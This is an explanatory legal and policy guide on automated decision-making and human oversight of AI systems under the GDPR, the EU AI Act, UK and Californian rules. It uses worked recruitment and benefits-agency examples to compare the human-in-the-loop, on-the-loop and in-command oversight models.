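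The right to a fair hearing depends on who is deciding. A public authority that applies EU law must generally hear people before deciding against them. A private employer has no such duty towards job applicants, but a woman who suspects discrimination must be able to take her case to court, and she will have little evidence if she never learns that a score existed. Dignity rarely decides a case like this one. It would matter more if a tool read emotions from applicants' faces, and the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

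### Whether the interference is justified

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit on a right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate to serve a general interest that the EU recognises or to protect the rights of others. A system that limits a right without a legal basis therefore fails this test, regardless of its benefits.

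The Hague District Court applied a very similar test in February 2020 to SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to find possible benefit fraud. The court assessed the legislation against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people the system flagged could check how the model worked, and the court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance. A government can therefore lose a case by keeping its system secret, even if the system is good, because it has to show that the interference with private life is proportionate.

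No law requires the logistics company to score CVs, so it would probably rely on its legitimate interests. This legal basis in the GDPR requires the company to show that the processing is necessary and to weigh its interests against those of the applicants. The assessor should look for a less intrusive method that would work about as well. The company could ask all applicants whether they can work nights and whether they hold a forklift licence. If that left 500 applicants, a recruiter could read their CVs in 25 hours at three minutes each. The questions would still exclude people automatically, but applicants would know the criteria, and nobody would lose points for having raised a child.

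### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR governs solely automated decisions, including those based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

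In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the court considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

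The judges rejected that argument. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not do so because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

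The court did not quantify "strongly", so an assessor should check how often the outcome departs from the score. If the 60 people whom the recruiter invites are nearly always the 60 with the highest scores, she draws strongly on the tool even though she reads every CV in the top 100. It is unclear how much independent judgement she would have to add for the score to no longer count as the decision. The company also cannot avoid the rules by buying the scores from a vendor. A vendor that produces them for its own purposes may itself be taking automated decisions, as SCHUFA was, but if the vendor only follows the company's instructions, the company remains responsible.

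Companies most often rely on the word "solely" in Article 22. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the word in its guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

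Courts have since examined what reviewers did. Uber, the ride-hailing company, closed the accounts of several drivers from the UK and Portugal for alleged fraud and said that a specialised team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its employees had any real influence on the outcome, and that the drivers had been unable to give their side. The judges considered the human review little more than symbolic and treated the closures as solely automated. The same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions about work and fares. A company that keeps no record of what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the system will struggle to defend itself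 against a claim like the Uber drivers'.

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, prompted by complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 the company's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that the company "fundamentally" disagrees with the decision and says that people are now involved and drivers can challenge a deactivation. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) calculates that the fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in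 2025, about half of the 4% that the GDPR allows.

The Dutch case also suggests how serious an effect has to be. The authority considered temporary suspensions serious enough because drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. Recruitment is a clearer case, because the GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

These tests give different results for different applicants ranked by the tool. The recruiter reads the top 100 applications, and whether her involvement is meaningful depends on how she works. The other 1,900 applicants lose their chance of a job because of their scores, without anyone considering their applications. Although a human makes every hire, as the company says, most of its decisions are rejections. Telling the recruiter to glance at every CV would not help much. At ten seconds each, she would get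 through the 1,900 in just over five hours and could hardly notice that the tool had misjudged someone.

The company could still look for an exception. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is weak here because an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job. For the contract exception, the Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist. Reading 2,000 CVs at three minutes each would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. That seems manageable for twenty permanent jobs, so the company would find it hard to show that automation is necessary. Even if it succeeded, it would have to let rejected applicants ask for human intervention, state their view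 and contest the decision.

Regulators are likely to ask recruiters about this soon. Europe's data protection authorities have chosen automated candidate screening and the right in Article 22 as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2027, according to the European Data Protection Board's November 2026 announcement, *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*. Each authority decides whether to take part.

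### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of the conditions under which organisations may take one. The conditions are largely the existing exceptions, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

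The Commission presents the package as simplification, and the current wording does cause difficulty. A bank that approves small loans online in five minutes cannot easily tell whether automation is "necessary" when a clerk could do the same work in two days. Under the proposal, the bank would know that it may automate the decision, and the customer could still ask for a human review afterwards.

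Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the civil liberties network European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that companies could justify automation merely by designing a service around it. Necessity would then depend on the business model rather than on whether automation was objectively indispensable.

The ranking tool supports her objection. Today the company has to explain why nobody can spend 100 hours reading CVs. Under the proposed text, it would only have to show that it must choose among applicants before signing a contract with any of them, which is obvious. The right to a human review would remain, but it protects the bank's customer better than the applicant. A customer refused a loan within five minutes can guess that software was responsible, whereas an applicant who gets a polite email after two weeks will probably assume that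 somebody read the CV.

The member states have so far resisted the change. In February 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org published a first draft of the position of the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate. The draft deleted the Commission's change to Article 22, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises its amendments to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, which suggests the deletion survived. Negotiations with the European Parliament start only after Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until a new law is adopted. The change could return even if the Council wins, because the Commission has hinted at a larger data protection reform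 following a general review of the EU's digital rules.

### How the UK and California define human involvement

The UK has already loosened its rules further than the Commission proposed. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A company can now base most solely automated decisions on its legitimate interests if it provides safeguards. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must follow rules adopted by California's privacy regulator.

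| Rules | What counts as human involvement | What follows if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome | The decision is unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits it |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by how far the decision relies on profiling | The decision is usually lawful with information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it |
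| California | The person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | The business must give notice and access to information, and often a way to opt out |

The 1,900 unread applications had no human involvement under any of these definitions, but the consequences are quite different in each jurisdiction. In the UK the company could probably continue, provided it told applicants about the automated rejection and gave them a real chance to have a person look again. Stricter British rules for sensitive data apply if the tool draws on an applicant's health, religion or trade union membership, which a CV can reveal through a gap year for treatment or a list of voluntary work. In California the company might not even have to offer an opt-out, because hiring tools used only to assess people's ability to do the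 job are exempt if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

For the 100 applicants whose CVs the recruiter reads, the Californian definition is the easiest to test. An assessor can ask her what the difference between scores of 71 and 74 means. If she does not know, her review fails the first part of the definition, however long she spends on each file. European assessors can ask the same question, because a reviewer who misunderstands the score is unlikely to have the competence the Working Party required. The British wording leaves more to interpretation, and the government can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

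The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. It expected to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. Anyone using the March text should check whether the ICO has replaced it.

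### Why a human reviewer does not change the high-risk class

Suppose the company hires more recruiters, who read all 2,000 CVs with care and often disagree with the ranking. Its decisions are then no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. The tool is still a high-risk system under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

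The difference comes from what each law regulates. Article 22 concerns an individual decision, so what a person did in that case matters. The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider states before anyone can know how carefully a customer's recruiters will work. Another, practical reason is that human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. If a provider could leave the class by promising oversight, it would escape the rules that make the oversight effective, along with those on data quality, accuracy and documentation.

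Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including systems to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. A provider can exempt a system on that list if it only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
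- prepares for an assessment.

Human involvement can help to show that a system's task is really this limited. A system that profiles people remains high-risk in any case.

The ranking tool cannot be exempted from the high-risk category, because it predicts how well people will perform at work, which is profiling. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission's draft treats tools that rank candidates as high-risk but would exempt CV parsers, which only extract information such as dates and qualifications. Even if a provider sold a parser and a scoring module as separate products, the Commission would assess them together when their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants.

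A company can also take on a provider's duties by accident. If the recruiter uploads the CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking, the company may be changing the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. It could then have to prepare the technical documentation and declare that the system conforms with the Act, which few human resources departments have the skills to do. It would be much easier to prohibit staff from using chatbots to compare candidates.

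These answers rest partly on draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened to comments until 23 June. There was no formal timetable for adopting a final version (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The central point is still fairly safe, because the Act itself lists recruitment tools, and the list contains no exception for tools with a human reviewer.

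### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except when the system is used in critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The logistics company belongs to none of these groups, so it does not have to do the assessment, but a public hospital that bought the same tool would have to.

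Article 27 specifies what the assessment must describe. The hospital might answer like this:

| What the deployer must describe | An invented answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | First selection of applicants for nursing and office jobs |
| How long and how often it will use it | Two years, with about 40 recruitment rounds a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, and particularly those with career breaks, disabilities or foreign diplomas |
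| The specific risks of harm to them | The tool may rank foreign nursing diplomas low because few current staff have them |
| How people will oversee the system | A recruiter reads every CV before seeing its score and gives a reason for each rejection |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Suspend the tool, read the affected applications again and give complaints to a named manager |

The answer about foreign diplomas is more useful than "there is a risk of bias" because it is specific enough to test, by comparing how the tool ranks nurses with equivalent training from different countries.

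The hospital must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it does not need approval before it starts using the system. It can build on its data protection impact assessment and on studies by the provider, and it must update its answers when they are no longer accurate. The 2019 guidelines recommended assessing risks to fundamental rights before development began. Article 27 applies after the hospital has chosen a product, when it can change its own procedures more easily than the model. The hospital should therefore do the assessment before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another product.

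The duty begins in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules for Annex III uses. The logistics company could answer the same questions voluntarily with little extra work, because its data protection impact assessment already has to cover the risks to applicants' rights. Most of the answers can come from its recruitment records, but it cannot describe its human oversight until it has decided what form that oversight will take.

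## Choosing between human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command

A deployer that knows its legal duties must still decide what people will do about the system once it is running. The expert group described three models of oversight in the 2019 guidelines:

| Model | The expert group's definition |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The capability for a person to intervene in "every decision cycle of the system" |
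| Human-on-the-loop | The "capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with "monitoring the system's operation" |
| Human-in-command | The "capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and the ability to decide when and how to use it |

Human-in-command can mean deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion staff have when they use it, or making sure that someone can override it.

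The High-Level Expert Group on AI did not treat human-in-the-loop as the ideal and the other models as concessions, writing that intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". An automatic brake leaves no time for anyone to approve it, and the woman with the robotic arm would lose ten minutes of every meal to approvals. The group's 2020 checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, repeats the definitions but omits this remark, so people who work only from the checklist will not see it.

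The group's definition of human-on-the-loop covers the design stage as well as the monitoring that the term usually brings to mind. Someone who monitors the logistics company's ranking tool may notice after a month that it marks down applicants with gaps in employment. If she can only watch, the tool will keep marking them down. To meet the definition, the company needs a way to get the tool changed. If it bought the tool, it needs a contract clause that provides for such changes.

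All three definitions describe a capability that a person can have without ever using. A recruiter, for example, could open any of the 1,900 CVs that her screening software rejects. Read literally, the human-in-the-loop definition puts her in the loop for all of them, even though nobody considers them. A deployer should therefore record how many decisions a person will actually examine, and for how long.

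### Where the terms came from

Engineers were ranking ways to divide work between people and computers long before the guidelines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build an undersea robot that worked alone, so the question was how much of the job to give to a computer. At level 1 of their ten-level scale, the person does everything until handing the task to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer determines whether to do the job, does it, and reports to a person only if its program calls for that.

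Levels 5 and 6 are the most important for oversight. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. If the operator is distracted, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

Military planners later used the word "loop" to describe much the same difference. In 2009 the US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, which covered unmanned aircraft up to 2047, predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. The planners expected computers to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to micro- or nanoseconds, while people kept the power to override the system instantaneously. However, a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react even to a signal they expect, and in that time a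 system with a one-microsecond cycle completes 250,000 cycles. A person can therefore stop such an operation but cannot step in before any particular decision. The planners also wanted commanders to set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, which is closer to what the expert group later called human-in-command.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons adopted the terms. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a person's command, while an on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under an operator who can override it. The organisation counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the operator made no real difference. By contrast, a 2012 US directive treats weapons with a person on the loop as one kind of autonomous weapon, which it calls a "human-supervised autonomous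 weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

Human-in-command comes from a debate about work and society. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* on 31 May 2017. In the EESC's press release, the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for people to keep control of machines "at all times". She wanted people to have technical control and also to decide "if, when and how" AI enters daily life, including which jobs and which medical decisions to give it. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she also meant that a machine may take a decision only if a human being can explain its reasons, and that people should take the high-risk decisions themselves.

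Muller later joined the expert group, whose definition is narrower. The EESC wanted society to be in command, but under the guidelines the person in command may simply be a manager who decides when the organisation uses a product. In the rent case, that would be the head of the agency, and the tenants would have no say.

### How the same term can mean opposite things

*Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from a testing company and a research centre, equates human-in-command with a person's active involvement in all of a system's decisions. Its example is a calculator, on which the user triggers every operation. Under the guidelines, by contrast, someone can be in command without taking part in any individual decision. The white paper acknowledges that people in the field use the terms vaguely and inconsistently.

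Singapore's middle term is human "over the loop" instead of "on the loop". *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of the framework's first edition, describes a person who keeps partial control and can adjust the system's parameters. The PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, clarified the term in the second edition in January 2020 by explaining the person's supervisory role.

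| Where the terms appear | In the loop | On or over the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | Can intervene in every decision | Can intervene in the design and monitors the running system | Oversees the whole activity and decides when and how to use the system |
| Human Rights Watch | The weapon fires only on command | The weapon fires by itself, but an operator can override it | No such category |
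| Kopeinik and colleagues | Takes part in an essential share of the decisions | Monitors and steps in if the system fails or is likely to | Takes an active part in all decisions |
| Singapore's framework | Keeps full control while the AI system offers suggestions | Adjusts parameters and keeps partial control | No such category |

Definitions of human-on-the-loop often leave out the design stage. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), for instance, describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. The meaning of human-in-the-loop varies even more. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute use it in *Humans in the loop* for human involvement at "strategic points" in a process, which may leave most decisions without any. According to the IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, the term typically refers in machine learning to people who label data or review outputs when a model is trained,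 evaluated or running. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a product as human-in-the-loop because contractors labelled its training data, even if no person looks at any decision about a customer.

Buyers can avoid the problem by describing the arrangement in the contract instead of using these terms. For example, "A caseworker reads every proposed refusal before it goes out and can change it" specifies who acts, on which decisions, and whether they act before or after the harm.

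### Why the models are layers

In the guidelines, human-in-the-loop oversight applies to individual decisions, human-on-the-loop to the design and running of the system, and human-in-command to the whole activity. An organisation can use all three models. The expert group evidently expected this, because its checklist lets assessors tick as many models as apply.

The definitions also imply that human-in-command is always needed. Someone in the organisation has to decide how much discretion staff have and ensure that the system's decisions can be overridden, even if they do this carelessly by accepting a product's default settings. These choices determine how far anyone is in the loop. The organisation still has to decide how many individual decisions people should examine and how closely they should watch the rest.

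This holds only for the guidelines' definitions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, each task is at one level at a time. Kopeinik and colleagues also arrange their categories by degree of automation, so someone who learned the terms from their work would expect to choose only one.

A more recent framework, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), offers a way to test the idea of layers. It draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to work out what effective oversight consists of. It separates the task, such as finding a bleed in a head scan, from the oversight of that task, and divides the oversight into at least three layers. At each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

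In the real-time layer, which is human-in-the-loop, people correct or halt single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, which corresponds to human-on-the-loop, people review results over days or weeks and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. For example, a designer might notice that the model has become less accurate since the hospital changed its scanners. The expert group was right to include the design stage in human-on-the-loop, because monitoring across many cases mostly reveals problems that only a change to the system can fix.

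The compliance layer fits human-in-command less well. In this layer, people enforce regulations and contracts, as when a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. Human-in-command is broader because a hospital can comply with every rule and still have good reason to stop using a tool. Gaube and colleagues include such decisions in their radiology example, where a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it gets wrong. But they present these as interventions and have no separate layer for them. Human-on-the-loop has no exact equivalent among the layers either, since an operator who halts a running system is acting in the real-time layer.

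The comparison therefore supports combining the models, although the two sets of layers do not match one to one. Gaube and colleagues add that the layers consist of roles, so the radiologist who uses the tool can also oversee it in real time. She needs a way to refer problems she cannot solve to someone who can. If she cannot report a recurring error to the designers, for example, she will have to keep correcting it.

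Adding layers of oversight can also lead each overseer to rely on the others. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk of blurred responsibility between its two designated overseers. The template also helped clarify who was responsible for what in air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises did not measure whether layered oversight reduces harm.

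### What the choice depends on

The law sometimes dictates which model to use. If no exception in Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a person must be meaningfully involved in each significant decision. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before a deployer acts on remote biometric identification, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Where the law leaves the choice open, the deployer has to make it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, points out that no single model suits every system.

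A person can be in the loop only if the time before an output takes effect is longer than the time they need to notice a problem, understand it and act. People monitoring a system also need time to respond, and they are generally bad at staying alert when they rarely have to intervene. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. But designers can often choose how much time is available. The logistics company waits two weeks before sending its rejections, which leaves plenty of time for review. A benefits agency could hold its refusal letters overnight with little inconvenience to anyone.

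**Volume.** The hours of review required equal the number of decisions multiplied by the time each one needs. The EDPS considers it often impractical to review every decision in real time in fields such as welfare. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows what can happen when an organisation assigns reviewers without accounting for the time they need. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. The US Air Force, facing a similar limit, planned to change its pilots' role. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, a colonel explains that a pilot who now flies one drone should in future be in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous ones (human-on-the-loop), while a human would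 still decide on airstrikes (human-in-the-loop).

**Severity.** If a wrong decision could take away someone's liberty or home, or harm their health, a person should examine it before it takes effect. For the gravest decisions, the EDPS describes the four-eyes principle, under which a second person either checks the first person's decision or decides independently. Independent decisions take about twice as much work as one review, but they prevent the first person's view from influencing the second.

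**Reversibility.** If the deployer can fully undo an error, checking a sample of decisions afterwards may be enough. The assessor should judge whether an error can be undone from the affected person's side. An agency that wrongly stops a payment may consider the error fixed when it pays the arrears two months later, but by then the recipient may have been evicted.

**Visibility of errors.** Some errors show up in a single file, such as a payslip attributed to the wrong person, but others appear only across many files. The recruiter who read 20 women's CVs and 80 men's could have judged each one fairly and still not noticed that the tool favoured men, because the evidence was in the CVs she never opened. Adding reviewers would not help with this kind of error, so the company needs someone to compare results across groups. Even then, some errors stay hidden, because a person wrongly refused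 may go away and the system never receives the correct answer. A deployer that cannot find out whether its decisions were right has a strong reason not to automate them.

The criteria can pull in different directions. A system that makes grave decisions within milliseconds needs a person in the loop because of the severity and cannot have one because of the speed. The deployer then has to slow the system down, restrict it to less serious decisions, or rely on testing. Each model also has its own costs and blind spots:

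| Model | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Staff time and delay on every decision, plus errors that reviewers introduce themselves | Patterns across cases, and individual errors when reviewers hurry |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitoring tools, analysts, and access to people who can change the system | Wrong decisions that look normal, and harm done before anyone notices a trend |
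| Human-in-command | Senior people's time, independent information, and a way to work without the system | Individual cases, and any problem that nobody reports upwards |

Human-in-command also needs people who can use their power in time. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The government had the power to stop the system, but it abandoned the A-level grades four days after students received them, when the harm was already public.

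### An agency with 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose an AI system at a benefits agency decides 10,000 cases a day. A careful review takes six minutes, so reviewing every case would take 1,000 hours, or about 167 reviewers working six hours each. The agency has 20 reviewers. If they looked at every case, they would have about 43 seconds for each one, barely enough to open the file and read the system's recommendation. The agency could say that it had a human in the loop, but its reviewers would be in much the same position as the operators who, in Human Rights Watch's view, made no real difference.

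The agency could instead have the system flag the 5% of cases that seem most doubtful. Reviewing those 500 cases takes 50 hours, which nine people can manage. The other 9,500 decisions go out without human review, including any that are wrong.

The flags determine how many wrong decisions go unreviewed. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong and the flags catch 120 of them, the other 80 pass without review. A system that flags cases only when its own confidence is low will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The agency should therefore add flags that do not depend on the system's confidence, such as flags for cases where someone's declared income conflicts with tax records or where the person describes hardship that no document covers.

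After handling the flagged cases, the 20 reviewers have 70 hours left each day, enough to check 700 of the remaining cases at random. These checks will find only about six of the 80 wrong decisions each day. The EDPS warns that such sampling usually takes place after decisions have taken effect and does not protect people whose cases aren't picked. The checks are still worth doing because after 20 working days the agency will have examined 14,000 unflagged cases and found about 118 errors, enough to see where they cluster.

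Suppose half of the errors that the system does not flag concern self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. The agency receives 600 cases a day from this group, and the system flags 100 of them. Of the 500 it does not flag, 40 are wrong, or 8%. For everyone else, 40 of the 9,000 unflagged cases are wrong, or less than 0.5%. The on-the-loop analysts who discover this difference can ask the provider to retrain the system, but that may take months.

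Someone in command can act the next day by sending all self-employed cases to people. Those 600 cases take 60 hours. The 400 flagged cases from other applicants take 40, and the remaining 20 hours allow 200 random checks. The same 20 reviewers now let about 39 wrong decisions through instead of 74:

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Wrong decisions that still go out each day |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on every case | 167 | None |
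| 43 seconds on every case | 20 | Unknown, perhaps most of the 200 |
| Flagged cases only | 9 | 80 |
| Flagged cases and 700 random checks | 20 | About 74 |
| All self-employed cases, other flagged cases and 200 random checks | 20 | About 39 |

These figures hold only if reviewers find every error in a six-minute review, which is optimistic. Self-employed cases may also take longer than average. If each one takes 12 minutes, they would use up all 120 hours, and the agency would have to hire more people or give up its other checks.

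Another option is to narrow what the system may decide by letting it grant applications but leaving every refusal to a person. With 1,500 proposed refusals a day, review would take 150 hours and 25 reviewers, five more than the agency has. An award that is too low should also count as a refusal. Nobody would check grants before they went out, and public funds would bear the loss from wrong ones unless the agency later demanded the money back from people who had already spent it.

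The last option is to stop the system. The expert group's checklist includes a question about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely. At a benefits agency, a stop button is easier to provide than to use. Without the system, 20 reviewers can decide at most 1,200 cases a day, so 8,800 people would join a queue on the first day. Managers who know this will be slow to switch the system off, whatever its error rate. To be in command in practice, the agency needs a fallback, such as provisional payments. It also needs to set a threshold in advance. For example, it could stop automated decisions if more than 2% of those randomly checked in a week are wrong. If managers choose the threshold after seeing bad results, they will probably choose one that lets them continue.

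### Less oversight calls for more testing

The best arrangement with 20 reviewers leaves 8,800 of the 10,000 decisions unexamined. Under the expert group's rule, such a gap in oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance. The group did not say how much more, so the deployer has to work that out from the decisions the reviewers will not see.

For the benefits agency, this means testing the system before launch on past cases decided by experienced caseworkers, and reporting the results separately for each large group of applicants. The overall error rate of 2% hides a much higher rate for self-employed people. Each group also needs enough cases. If testers check 600 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.5%. With 60 cases, finding no errors would show only that it is below about 5%. The agency should repeat the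 tests whenever the provider updates the model, since no reviewer will notice if the 8,800 unseen decisions get worse.

Stricter governance could require a named manager to approve each update, allow outside auditors to inspect the random checks, and require the agency to publish the results of those checks. These measures cost far less than hiring the 147 extra reviewers needed to examine every case properly.

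Having more reviewers does not justify testing a system less. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments that were sometimes dangerously wrong. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it.

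## Giving overseers the authority, information and time to intervene

The oncologists who used Watson had the final say on every treatment, but this was not enough for effective oversight. Under any oversight model, overseers need the authority, information and time to intervene. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what the provider must build to support this, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must add.

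### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article as it stood in July 2026. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. If a provider knows that busy caseworkers will treat "refusal recommended" as an instruction, it must design the system with that in mind. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so it does not replace fixing a known fault.

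Under paragraph 3, the measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the rent case, the provider could build in a screen that shows the housing record next to the man's form, and the agency could carry out a rule that two people must read every refusal. A buyer should read the instructions for use before signing, because a cheap product that needs two reviewers for each decision may cost more overall than an expensive one that needs one.

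Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give overseers, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the caseworker in the rent case would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | To know that it confuses flatmates with couples, and to see when refusals suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and an interface that remind her the recommendation may be wrong |
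| Interpret the output correctly | To know whether "82% match" is the chance that the man has a partner or the similarity between two addresses |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | To decide the case without the recommendation, replace a refusal with an award, or withdraw a letter that has already gone out |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A control that halts new recommendations without losing half-processed applications |

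All five concern what the product makes possible. They don't ensure that the caseworker has the time to use these functions or her manager's permission to do so, and an override button is of little use if everyone in the office is afraid to press it.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 requires two people to separately verify and confirm a match from remote biometric identification, which typically means comparing faces on camera with a database. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

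It matters that the two reviewers check each match separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If they make the same mistakes, for instance because both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the figure stays close to one in ten. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first reviewer's answer, and both should have better images than the one the system used, if any exist.

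EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-reviewer rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the second check disproportionate. In these areas a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception removes the check for some of the people who need it most. An authority can still choose to require two reviewers.

### What the deployer must add

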